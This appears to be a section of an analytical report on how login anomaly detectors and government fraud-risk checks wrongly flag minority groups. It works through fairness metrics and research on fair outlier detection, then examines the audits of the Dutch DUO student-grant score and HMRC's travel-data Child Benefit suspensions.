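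Google's recovery process in 2018 relied on much the same evidence as its login checks. Google blocked attempts from devices or networks it considered high-risk, and sometimes required several challenges in a row. Even people on a device or network that Google recognized passed only 42% of text-message challenges, 22% of security questions and 13% of questions about when they had created the account. Printed backup codes, which work without a phone, succeeded only 7% of the time, mostly because people could not find them. Someone who has lost their device and moved to a new place would presumably do worse.

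Many passkey systems reduce this problem by copying a user's passkeys to their other devices through an Apple, Google or password-manager account, so a user who breaks one phone can sign in on the next. But they first have to get back into that account, and someone who owned only the broken phone may have no way left to prove their identity. Lauren, in *How Google lets users swing in the wind without their data*, argues that Google's recovery process fails these people. This is an opinion without figures, but it fits Google's own advice that anyone who cannot solve a challenge should return to a trusted device.

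Services can also delay recovery. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on web authentication, explains that Google sometimes makes a user wait so that the real owner has time to refuse the request. This check does not depend on place or device, but owners often fail to recognise a malicious attempt when warned of one. Genuine users suffer most from the delay when they have no other account or phone to use in the meantime.

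People without a stable device gain least from the new methods. Anyone who could unlock a library computer could use a passkey stored on it. DBSC does not yet work on machines without a security chip, which are often older and cheaper, although Google is exploring keys stored in software for them. A hardware security key would work on many shared computers, but it costs money and is easy to lose. Even users who had chosen one passed only 67% of Google's security-key challenges.

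Sleeper and colleagues recommend that designers test a login system by imagining a user who has only a public computer, or who suddenly loses their phone number. For George, a service could accept a code printed in advance and kept by someone he trusts, such as a shelter worker. He then wouldn't need a charged phone, but the shelter worker would have part of what a thief needs to get into his email.

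## Experiments on why small groups are flagged more often

No large login service seems to publish its error rates by group, so most of the evidence on why some groups are flagged more often comes from experiments. Most of these use general datasets, such as census records, tweets and photographs of faces, rather than login records. They can show why a detector flags members of a small group more often, but not how many real customers this affects.

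### How a detector penalises a group it cannot see

Suppose a service has 9,000 users who usually log in around 2 p.m. and 1,000 night-shift workers who usually log in around 10 p.m. In both groups, login times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours. The detector has no record of who works nights, so it calculates one average (2:48 p.m.) and one standard deviation (about 3.1 hours) for everyone. It flags any login more than two of these standard deviations from the average, or before about 8:30 a.m. and after about 9 p.m. As a result, it flags 0.35% of the day users' genuine logins and 68% of the night workers'.

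If the groups were the same size, the average would be 6 p.m. and the accepted hours would run from about 9 a.m. to 3 a.m. The detector would then flag 0.7% of genuine logins in each group. The night workers behave the same way in both cases, and only their share of the users differs.

Removing group membership from the data does not help, because the login hour still reveals it, and the browser's language or the internet provider can too. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) points out that every such proxy adds another way for a minority to stand out to a detector. It also warns of a feedback loop in which investigators mostly examine the minority, so they mostly find offenders there, and a later detector may learn from those findings.

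Detectors that learn can have the same bias. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Records it rebuilds badly count as anomalies. Training minimises the total error, and fitting the largest group reduces that error most. A small group adds little to the total, so its members may all have higher errors, as *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) explains.

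A detector that compares users only with their own history largely avoids flagging small groups more often. But new and occasional users have little history, so a score like LinkedIn's judges them using figures for all users.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

In a hypothetical example with 10,000 users in two groups, thieves hijack 1% of the accounts in each group. The detector catches 80% of hijacks in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1% of genuine users in group A and 10% in group B.

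| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Hijacked accounts | 90 | 10 |
| Hijacks caught | 72 | 8 |
| Genuine users flagged | 89 | 99 |
| All flags | 161 | 107 |
| Flag rate | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Share of flags that are right | 45% | 7.5% |

Group B has a tenth of the users and more than half of the false alarms. Researchers would judge this detector by three measures:

- Equal flag rates: the detector flags the same share of each group.
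- Equal false positive rates: it flags the same share of each group's genuine users.
- Equal precision: a flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

The detector fails all three. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine users in B and still caught 80% of the hijacks, it would pass all three, because hijacks are equally common in both groups.

The measures conflict when hijacks are more common in one group. Suppose 1% of group A's accounts and 5% of group B's 1,000 accounts are hijacked, and the detector has the same detection rate (80%) and false positive rate (1%) in both groups. It flags 1.8% of A and 5% of B, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 45% in A and 81% in B. To lower B's precision to 45%, it would have to flag 5.2% of B's genuine users. To lower B's flag rate to 1.8%, it could flag only 18 people, so even a perfect detector would miss 32 of the 50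 hijacks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the conflict to an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017. With p for the share of accounts that thieves have hijacked:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector raises no false alarms.

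A detector can also equalize false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in the group with the lower rate. In the book's example, a single threshold gives a false positive rate of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its rate to 26.9%, which nearly matches the first group's, but the detector then wrongly flags almost three times as many people in the second group. By the identity, precision in that group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

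*Data Governance* argues that the right measure depends on what a flag leads to. If it only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, but if it leads to detention, false positives do. A login challenge is only a second look for users who have their phone with them, but it locks out users who don't, so groups with equal false positive rates can still be locked out at different rates.

### A test for unfair lists of flagged people

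Checking one characteristic at a time can miss unfairness. *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) gives an example in which a detector flags two married men and two unmarried women, and passes two unmarried men and two married women. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, and the same is true of the people who pass. Yet the detector flags every married man and no unmarried man.

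Davidson and Ravi's test searches for a description, built from protected characteristics, that fits everyone flagged but few of the people who were not. If it finds one, a person judges whether the result is unfair. They applied the test to five established detectors on census data, using education, marital status, household relationship, race and sex. Each detector's score was the number of unflagged people the description also had to fit, divided by the number flagged. The scores ran from 0.41 to 0.63, where higher is fairer and 1 would mean that the description fitted as many unflagged people as flagged ones.

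They also ran the test on two sets of network attack records to time the software. These runs don't supply the missing security evidence, because the attacks were already labelled and whatever categories the records contained stood in for protected characteristics.

### Group size is only one cause

To find out which properties of a group lead to unfair results, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers. They then changed one group in a single respect and ran four detectors:

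- Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours.
- Isolation Forest cuts the data at random and suspects points that a few cuts can separate from the rest.
- DeepAE is an ordinary autoencoder.
- FairOD is the autoencoder from Shekhar and colleagues' paper, which they designed to flag groups equally.

| Change to one group | Result |
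|---|---|
| Fewer members | Isolation Forest and DeepAE wrongly flagged more of this group, and LOF more of the other. FairOD stayed balanced. |
| Fewer true outliers | All four had lower precision in this group. |
| More variable measurements | All four treated this group worse when outliers were scattered, but there was little effect when outliers formed a cluster. |
| Many small subgroups | LOF, DeepAE and FairOD wrongly flagged more of this group. Isolation Forest was only slightly unfair. |

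LOF reacted to group size in the opposite way from the other detectors because it scores each point locally. When a group shrinks, its members lie further apart, so random cuts isolate them more easily. LOF compares them with neighbours that are just as spread out, so even the group's true outliers become harder to detect.

Ding and colleagues conclude that biased data is not the only cause, since groups can differ in these ways naturally. Login data probably contains similar differences. Phone users' apparent locations vary more than those of people on fixed lines, and the group "migrants" consists of many small communities with different languages and providers. Nobody has run this experiment on logins, and the researchers caution that their simple simulations may not match real data.

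Tests on real photographs also suggest that small groups are not always flagged more often. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two detectors on about 63,000 pictures of faces with 111 labels, such as "male", "chubby" and "wearing hat". In more than 70% of the 222 results, people with and without the label had flag rates within 20% of each other. Of four possible explanations for unfairness, a group's size had the weakest correlation with it, and how hard the group's pictures were to compress had the strongest.

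How much more often a group was flagged could also differ greatly between collections. An autoencoder flagged people with beards about 3.2 times as often as others among celebrities, but only 1.06 times as often in a broader collection. A small group seems to be flagged more often because of its size only if its members also have an unusual value in something the detector measures. In the night-shift example, a thousand users who all logged in at 2 p.m. would not have been flagged more often than others.

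### The gap in security research

Recent work on intrusion detection rarely examines how detectors treat groups of people. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses "fairness" to mean that a detector should catch rare types of attack as reliably as common ones. In one badly tuned setting, the detection rate fell almost to zero for the rare types but stayed above 40% for the common ones. This result concerns missed attacks rather than wrongly flagged users.

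A single overall score can hide how many people a detector wrongly flags. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models on simulated records of employees, a few of whom were misusing their access. Two models had the same F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.80 for their final verdicts. In the initial screening, one had a false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41. The two would tie in a ranking by F1 alone, so the paper recommends always reporting the false positive rate as well. Comparing that rate between groups of employees would be a further step.

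The closest thing to evidence from a working system is one sentence about Facade, which Google uses to detect employees who misuse internal data. *Facade* (2024) says Google checks that "certain categories of employees are not over-represented" in the results, but gives no figures and does not name the categories.

A service that doesn't know which group each user belongs to can still estimate how much more often it wrongly flags one group than another. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses probabilities, so a user with a 70% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a member. The share of each group that the system wrongly flags is then an average weighted by these probabilities.

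A login service has the harder problem of knowing which flags were wrong. It usually learns that a flagged user is genuine when the user passes the challenge. Suppose 40 of the 99 genuine B users in the example cannot pass, while every genuine A user can, and the service records everyone who fails as a thief. It would then count 48 of its 107 flags in B as correct, which is 45%, the same as in A. The records would no longer show the unfairness, because each genuine user who fails the challenge makes the detector appear more accurate for that user's group.

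### What the remedies do to detection

The night-shift example can show what several common remedies would do. The last column concerns a thief who logs in at 10 p.m.

| Remedy | Genuine day logins flagged | Genuine night logins flagged | Does the detector flag the thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 68% | Yes |
| Ten times as many users in each group | 0.35% | 68% | Yes |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.7% | 0.7% | No |
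| Separate baselines | 4.6% | 4.6% | Only on day users' accounts |

Collecting more data helps if the service has too little from a group, but not if the group really is small, because its share of the data stays the same. Giving each group equal weight solves this second problem, but the detector then accepts almost any hour for everyone. In Shekhar and colleagues' experiments, a similar reweighting closed most of the gap between groups on one dataset and left it unchanged on another.

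Separate baselines keep more of the detector's power. Wiefling and colleagues recommend something similar, advising services to adapt login scoring to local conditions. Facade compares employees with their own colleagues, whom it identifies from meetings, code reviews and the management structure. In a simulated attack at Google, it could find three or four of 15 attackers if analysts investigated ten of the more than 100,000 employees each day. So comparison with peers can work with very few false alarms, but a baseline built from only a handful of people will be unreliable.

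A service can also keep one baseline and set a more lenient threshold for the group it flags too often. In the 10,000-user example, suppose this cuts B's false positive rate from 10% to 1% and its detection rate from 80% to 50%. The change would spare 89 genuine users and miss three more hijacks. Shekhar and colleagues note that using group membership this way may be illegal where the characteristic is protected. Ding and colleagues think it may sometimes be the only way to get equal results. However, it doesn't help a badly treated subgroup within a group.

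Requiring more evidence before flagging anyone reduces false positives but can widen the relative gap between groups. If an unusual sign appears in 5% of genuine A users and 10% of genuine B users, requiring three such independent signs lowers the false positive rates to 0.0125% and 0.1%, so B users are flagged eight times as often as A users instead of twice as often. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives a similar effect, where two to four times the exposure leads to more than 20 times as many false alerts near critical thresholds. It concludes that no threshold adjustment can remove the disparity. That seems right for a single shared threshold, but separate thresholds could remove it.

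FairOD is designed to flag groups at equal rates without using a person's group membership when it makes a decision. During training, it penalises the autoencoder if anomaly scores correlate with group membership. That penalty alone would allow what Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness", where a detector flags real outliers in one group and random people in the other. They therefore add a penalty for changing the order in which the ordinary autoencoder ranks people within each group.

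The researchers tested FairOD on two artificial datasets and four real ones. In the real datasets, the larger group was four times the size of the smaller, and 5% of each group were true outliers. The table gives flag rates for the larger group, then the smaller.

| Dataset | Smaller group | Ordinary autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners in a census | Women | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% |
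| Credit card defaults | Customers aged 25 or under | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% |
| Abusive tweets | Tweets classified as African-American dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% |
| Web advertisements | Chosen at random | 2.9%, 3.2% | 5.0%, 5.0% |

FairOD nearly closed the gap for tweets but did not change the one for credit cards. Shekhar and colleagues stress that detection hardly got worse, and their figures support this. However, detection was already weak for tweets. With FairOD, the AUC was about 0.57 for both groups, where 0.5 is random guessing, so FairOD mostly spread wrong flags more evenly. An earlier fair version of LOF, in *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020), also reportedly reduced detection performance only slightly.

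### Thieves who join the favoured group

Fairness research on people who change their behaviour to get a better decision usually studies loan applicants or users of online platforms. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that standard fairness rules do not guarantee a smaller gap between groups in the burden of making such changes. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) finds that a classifier designed to be fair can become less fair than an ordinary one once people adapt. It assumes that nobody can lie about their group.

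A thief can easily fake group membership if the service infers the group from the login itself. Suppose the service with separate baselines recognises night workers by a browser setting. A thief who copies the setting can log in at 10 p.m. to any of the 10,000 accounts without being flagged. If the service relies on each account's established history, the thief can do this only on the 1,000 accounts that belong to night workers. Facade's comparison groups are harder to join, because an employee would have to arrange meetings or code reviews with the right colleagues, who might wonder why.

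Relying on history still exposes the night workers, because it gives a thief who prefers to work at 10 p.m. a reason to target them. If enough thieves do, hijacks become more common in that group, and the service can no longer equalise flag rates, false positive rates and precision across groups at the same time.

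## Audits of location rules in Dutch student grants and British child benefit

The Dutch student finance agency and the British tax authority have also treated location as a sign of wrongdoing, but to detect benefit fraud rather than intruders. Public audits of both agencies' checks show in detail how this assumption affected people.

### How DUO scored students who had left home

The Dutch agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. The difference was about €200 a month, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and some students claimed it while living somewhere other than their registered address. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to choose whose living arrangements to check. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation that the education ministry commissioned from the consulting firm, explains that the score added up points for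 three things:

- Type of education: vocational students got the most points and university students the fewest.
- Age: younger students got more points.
- Distance: students got more points the closer they lived to their parents, measured in a straight line between the registered addresses.

DUO scored students from 0 to 180 and classed those with 60 points or more as high risk (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). An 18-year-old vocational student who rented a room very close to her parents' home would score much higher than a 22-year-old university student who lived across the country from theirs.

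Before any home visit, DUO's staff sorted students by score and then did a desk study, looking up details such as who else lived at the address and how large the home was. They ruled out a visit if the student lived in a student house, had a child or lived with a partner. Outside inspectors visited the remaining students and asked to see their rooms and belongings. If a visit was impossible, the inspectors could take statements from witnesses instead.

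DUO then decided whether the student lived there. Students who failed the check lost the larger grant and had to repay what they had received. DUO could also fine them up to half that amount for a first offence. Inspectors made about 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022.

Using distance makes some sense, because a student who only pretends to move out may find it easiest to register with a relative or friend nearby. But many students really do live close to their parents. PwC cites official figures showing that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents, once they have left home, live much closer to their parents on average than the children of parents without a migration background. They received extra points in the score for living nearby. Students who lived with a brother or an aunt also aroused suspicion, although the law entitled them to the larger grant.

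### What the Dutch audits compared

DUO did not record students' migration background, so PwC used their neighbourhoods as a proxy. It compared students living where at least 40% of residents had a migration background, about a quarter of all students, with everyone else. For each stage of the process, it divided the selection rate for students from other neighbourhoods by the rate for those from high-migration ones. If DUO selected 7% of the former and 10% of the latter, the result would be 0.7. PwC treated anything below 0.8 as disproportionate, following a rule that American government agencies have used since 1978. The European Union has no equivalent standard.

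The test covered 2014 and 2017 to 2022:

| Stage | Years in which selection was disproportionate |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 2014, 2017 and 2022 |
| Desk study | Every year |
| Decision after the home visit | 2014 |

The bias was therefore most consistent in the part of the process that people carried out. The staff's list of exceptions probably contributed to it, because it exempted student houses, where students without a migration background are over-represented. Residents of these houses usually choose their new housemates, which can lead to discrimination. By exempting the houses, DUO also assumed that some kinds of address were safe.

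Comparing neighbourhoods is likely to understate the bias, because both kinds of neighbourhood contain students of every background. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score flags 20% of students with a migration background and 10% of others. It then flags 15% of students in a neighbourhood where half have a migration background, and 11% in one where a tenth do. The neighbourhood rates differ by a factor of only 1.4, although the rates for the two groups of students differ by a factor of two.

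In 2024, Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, got better data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The office calculated how many students with each combination of education, age and distance had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. To protect privacy, it rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten people. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the score was twice as likely to label students with this background high risk as students of Dutch descent. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer*, a note to the minister, adds that bias also seemed to extend to the home visits, where PwC had found little of it.

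Holstege and colleagues also tested whether auditors could have found the problem without data on migration background. Their software grouped 214,599 students from 2014 using only the score's three inputs, to find groups with very different shares of high-risk ratings. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European background.

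| Students | Typical members | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Many students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Many vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The groups with more high-risk ratings also contained more students with a non-European background, but an auditor needed the statistics office's data to see this. With the software alone, an auditor could have found only that DUO suspected vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from the rules. Holstege and colleagues accept this limit and describe the software as a starting point for human experts.

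The table also helps to explain why the desk study mattered so much. The three groups contain about 43,000 students rated as high risk by the score, but DUO aimed for 4,000 visits a year, so staff had to choose which students the inspectors would visit.

### What two random samples revealed

DUO had checked random samples of grant holders in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how common misuse was, and PwC used the results to test the process. An audit of flagged students alone cannot show how many students misusing the grant the score missed.

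The score marked 26% of the students who were misusing the grant as a raised risk, and 24% of the honest ones. DUO would have done about as well by picking a quarter of the students at random.

The samples found misuse in high-migration neighbourhoods, but the score missed nine in ten of the misusers there, compared with five in ten elsewhere. This weakens the argument that the misuse justified extra checks in those neighbourhoods. Even this wide gap only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), so the samples probably contained few misusers, and the exact rates are uncertain.

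The score treated honest students from high-migration and other neighbourhoods about equally. Those from high-migration neighbourhoods faced more visits because of the desk study, where staff chose 86% of them for a visit, compared with 63% of honest students from other neighbourhoods. The score probably missed more of the misuse in high-migration neighbourhoods.

### Whether DUO could justify the inputs

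Under European law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO had difficulty showing that its three inputs were an appropriate way to find fraud.

PwC interviewed more than 50 people and studied about 3,500 documents, but found no risk analysis behind the score. Officials had drawn up the profile in a workshop, based on their experience, and limited it to data that DUO already held. They tested it on about 80 addresses in 2010 and checked it against their common sense. No internal or external expert formally validated it. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's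 use of the data was unlawful.

Officials had several warnings. According to papers from February 2010, the selected students were mainly vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In 2013, DUO's own team recorded "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. When the minister asked in 2022 about possible discrimination in DUO's selection methods, DUO replied that it saw no sign that these checks used characteristics derived from nationality. The inputs did not include such characteristics, but the reply did not address what distance and education were proxies for. DUO also said that an outside party should investigate, but PwC found no sign that anyone had done so.

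Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, and DUO stopped using the score. In March 2024, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and he apologised on behalf of the cabinet. The ministry acknowledged that it and DUO had designed the checks without a proper basis and maintained them poorly. The government later announced €61 million in compensation.

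In April 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Education told parliament that many former students said the fines and repayments had caused them mental health problems. DUO has begun to receive claims for damages, and the ministry is preparing a process to handle them.

In DUO's defence, the ministry pointed out that the system followed fixed rules and used no artificial intelligence. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the audits used "bias" in a statistical sense, which did not imply that anyone had deliberately selected certain groups. According to a follow-up letter on DUO's website, the agency still has to check where students live because some misuse the grant, but effective checks are hard to reconcile with privacy. Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random and is working with the ministry on a new process.

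### How a missing return record became an emigration

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may not ask them to confirm their claim until the child turns 16. To find parents who had left without reporting it, HMRC used travel records held by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders.

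*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how the check worked. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with passenger details from airlines and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

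The records did not reliably show where people were. Airlines send the details before departure, so someone who cancels a trip at the last minute can still appear to have left. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals was not in the systems the Home Office used to share data. The check also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

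Northern Ireland was especially badly affected. Many families there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin, where flights are often cheaper (The Irish Times, *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error*, 2025). They then travel home by road or rail across a land border without passport checks, so British records contain only their departure.

Mark Toal, a nurse in Belfast, travelled to England with his family in 2022 through Dublin airport. HMRC stopped his child benefit in October 2025. Families who made such trips looked like emigrants because the Home Office's data showed their flight home as a departure from the UK to Ireland, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

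A missing return record is good evidence of emigration only where nearly everyone who returns leaves a record. Suppose that 1,000 families fly abroad, ten of them emigrate, and a check flags every family without a return record. If 0.5% of the 990 returning families leave no record, the check flags the ten emigrants and five residents, and two thirds of its flags are correct. If 10% leave no record because more families take unrecorded routes home, it flags the ten emigrants and 99 residents, and only 9% of its flags are correct.

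### From a successful pilot to 23,794 suspensions

HMRC tested the check in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked at records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. They removed people who evidently still had a job in Britain, about one in eight of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible.

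The result in Northern Ireland was very different from the average. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left.

When HMRC expanded the check in August 2025, it made three changes:

- It moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
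- The matching covered trips over the past five years instead of the past 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and the agency noticed only after the expansion had begun. Toal's 2022 holiday would have been too old for the pilot.
- It sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which includes Ireland.

HMRC suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. A Belfast mother told The Detail that HMRC had asked her for hospital records, letters from her child's school and three months of bank statements. Even families who could eventually prove their eligibility had to gather evidence while their payments were suspended, much as a legitimate user who fails a login challenge is locked out until they can verify their identity.

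By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The newest figures come from a letter to parliament by its chief executive, Marks (2026), and describe the position in late July:

| | Whole UK | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | About 23,800 | 826 |
| Claimants found eligible | About 14,400 | 744 |
| Claimants found ineligible | About 9,300 | 82 |
| Share of closed cases found eligible | 61% | 90% |

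The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended without warning. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared when it brought back the PAYE check. HMRC had suspended their payments too, so 14,400 better measures how many eligible families the exercise affected. HMRC could have avoided these 5,327 suspensions, 22% of the total, by using records it already held.

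Neither total is exact. HMRC let some claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so a few of the 14,400 may have emigrated. It also ended the claims of people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who missed the letters or gave up. The number of claimants HMRC counts as ineligible has already fallen from 9,600 in February to 9,300 as people asked it to reconsider.

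### The savings and the changes

HMRC estimates that the first expansion saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million works out to about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or more than four years of payments for one child, so it probably includes payments that HMRC assumes would have continued for years. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects them to fall short of the roughly £350 million announced in 2024.

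HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and brought back a simpler PAYE check. It also apologised and repaid the families it had confirmed as eligible. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had put nobody in overall charge of the exercise and had made the main changes without a formal risk assessment.

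HMRC resumed the check in March 2026 with changes. Families now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and they need to send fewer documents. The travel data includes ferries and trains, and staff again check PAYE records first. HMRC also excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It briefly excluded everyone else in Northern Ireland, but reversed this after finding that those who had travelled elsewhere were about as likely to be ineligible as claimants in the rest of the UK. This is strong evidence that the earlier error came from the route people took rather than any difference in claimants' honesty.

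By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding ineligibility in nearly half of those. That is better than the earlier 39%, but it covers only a sixth of the new enquiries. HMRC also wants to resume looking further back in time to recover some of the lost savings. It promises to exclude absences from before a family's claim began, which would prevent one of the earlier mistakes, but older trips are harder for families to document.

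HMRC argues that the check found thousands of incorrect claims and that the alternative, asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility, would burden far more people. It says that staff, not software, decided whether to suspend payments, and that it corrected the problems within two to four weeks. The argument about burden is reasonable for a family that only has to answer a letter, but much weaker for one whose payments stop first. HMRC had described the burden as small in its assessment before the expansion.

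### Accurate distances and incomplete journeys

DUO and HMRC made different mistakes. DUO usually knew how far a student lived from their parents, but had no good evidence that a short distance indicated fraud. Measuring the distance more precisely would not have helped, because the distance would still have reflected the student's background. HMRC was right that a parent who emigrates may lose the benefit, but it treated gaps in its travel records as evidence that families had emigrated. Better data can largely solve this problem, and HMRC has made a start by adding ferry and train journeys.

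Both rules disadvantage some groups without naming them. Legal experts told The Detail that HMRC's treatment of families in Northern Ireland might also be unlawful discrimination. Unlike in the Dutch case, neither HMRC nor the National Audit Office has reached that conclusion.

HMRC's error came to light within about three months, while DUO's lasted more than a decade. A parent whose benefit stops after a holiday knows at once that something is wrong, and HMRC suspended thousands of families' payments within weeks, so its phone lines filled up. A student who gets a home visit cannot see whether inspectors visit other groups less often. DUO found only two appeals in 11 years that complained about profiling or how it selected students, but this lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that its checks were fair.

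### The records behind the audits

The Dutch audits needed information about student groups, which DUO did not have. PwC found a bias using neighbourhood data, and totals from the statistics office then showed that the bias was larger than PwC had found. Neither audit required giving auditors the background of any individual student. Both compared how often the process selected each group, which is only one of several possible tests of fairness.

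DUO's random samples were just as important, because they included students the score had not flagged. Britain's pilot also began with a random sample, but HMRC investigated only the claimants the travel data had flagged. HMRC can therefore estimate how many of its flags were wrong, but not how many emigrants the check missed.

Auditors also need to know how each case ended, and to wait until enough have closed. In November 2025, HMRC had found only 8% of its closed cases ineligible. By February 2026 the share was 41%, because eligible families had proved their eligibility first and HMRC had taken longer to confirm that the others were ineligible. An audit in November would have made the check seem much less accurate than it was.

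Gaps in the records limited both audits. PwC could not reproduce how DUO's staff had chosen students for visits, and some of the original analyses no longer existed. HMRC could not say how many families had received the long form, or how long it took on average to restore their payments. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC track claimants' experience and analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants.
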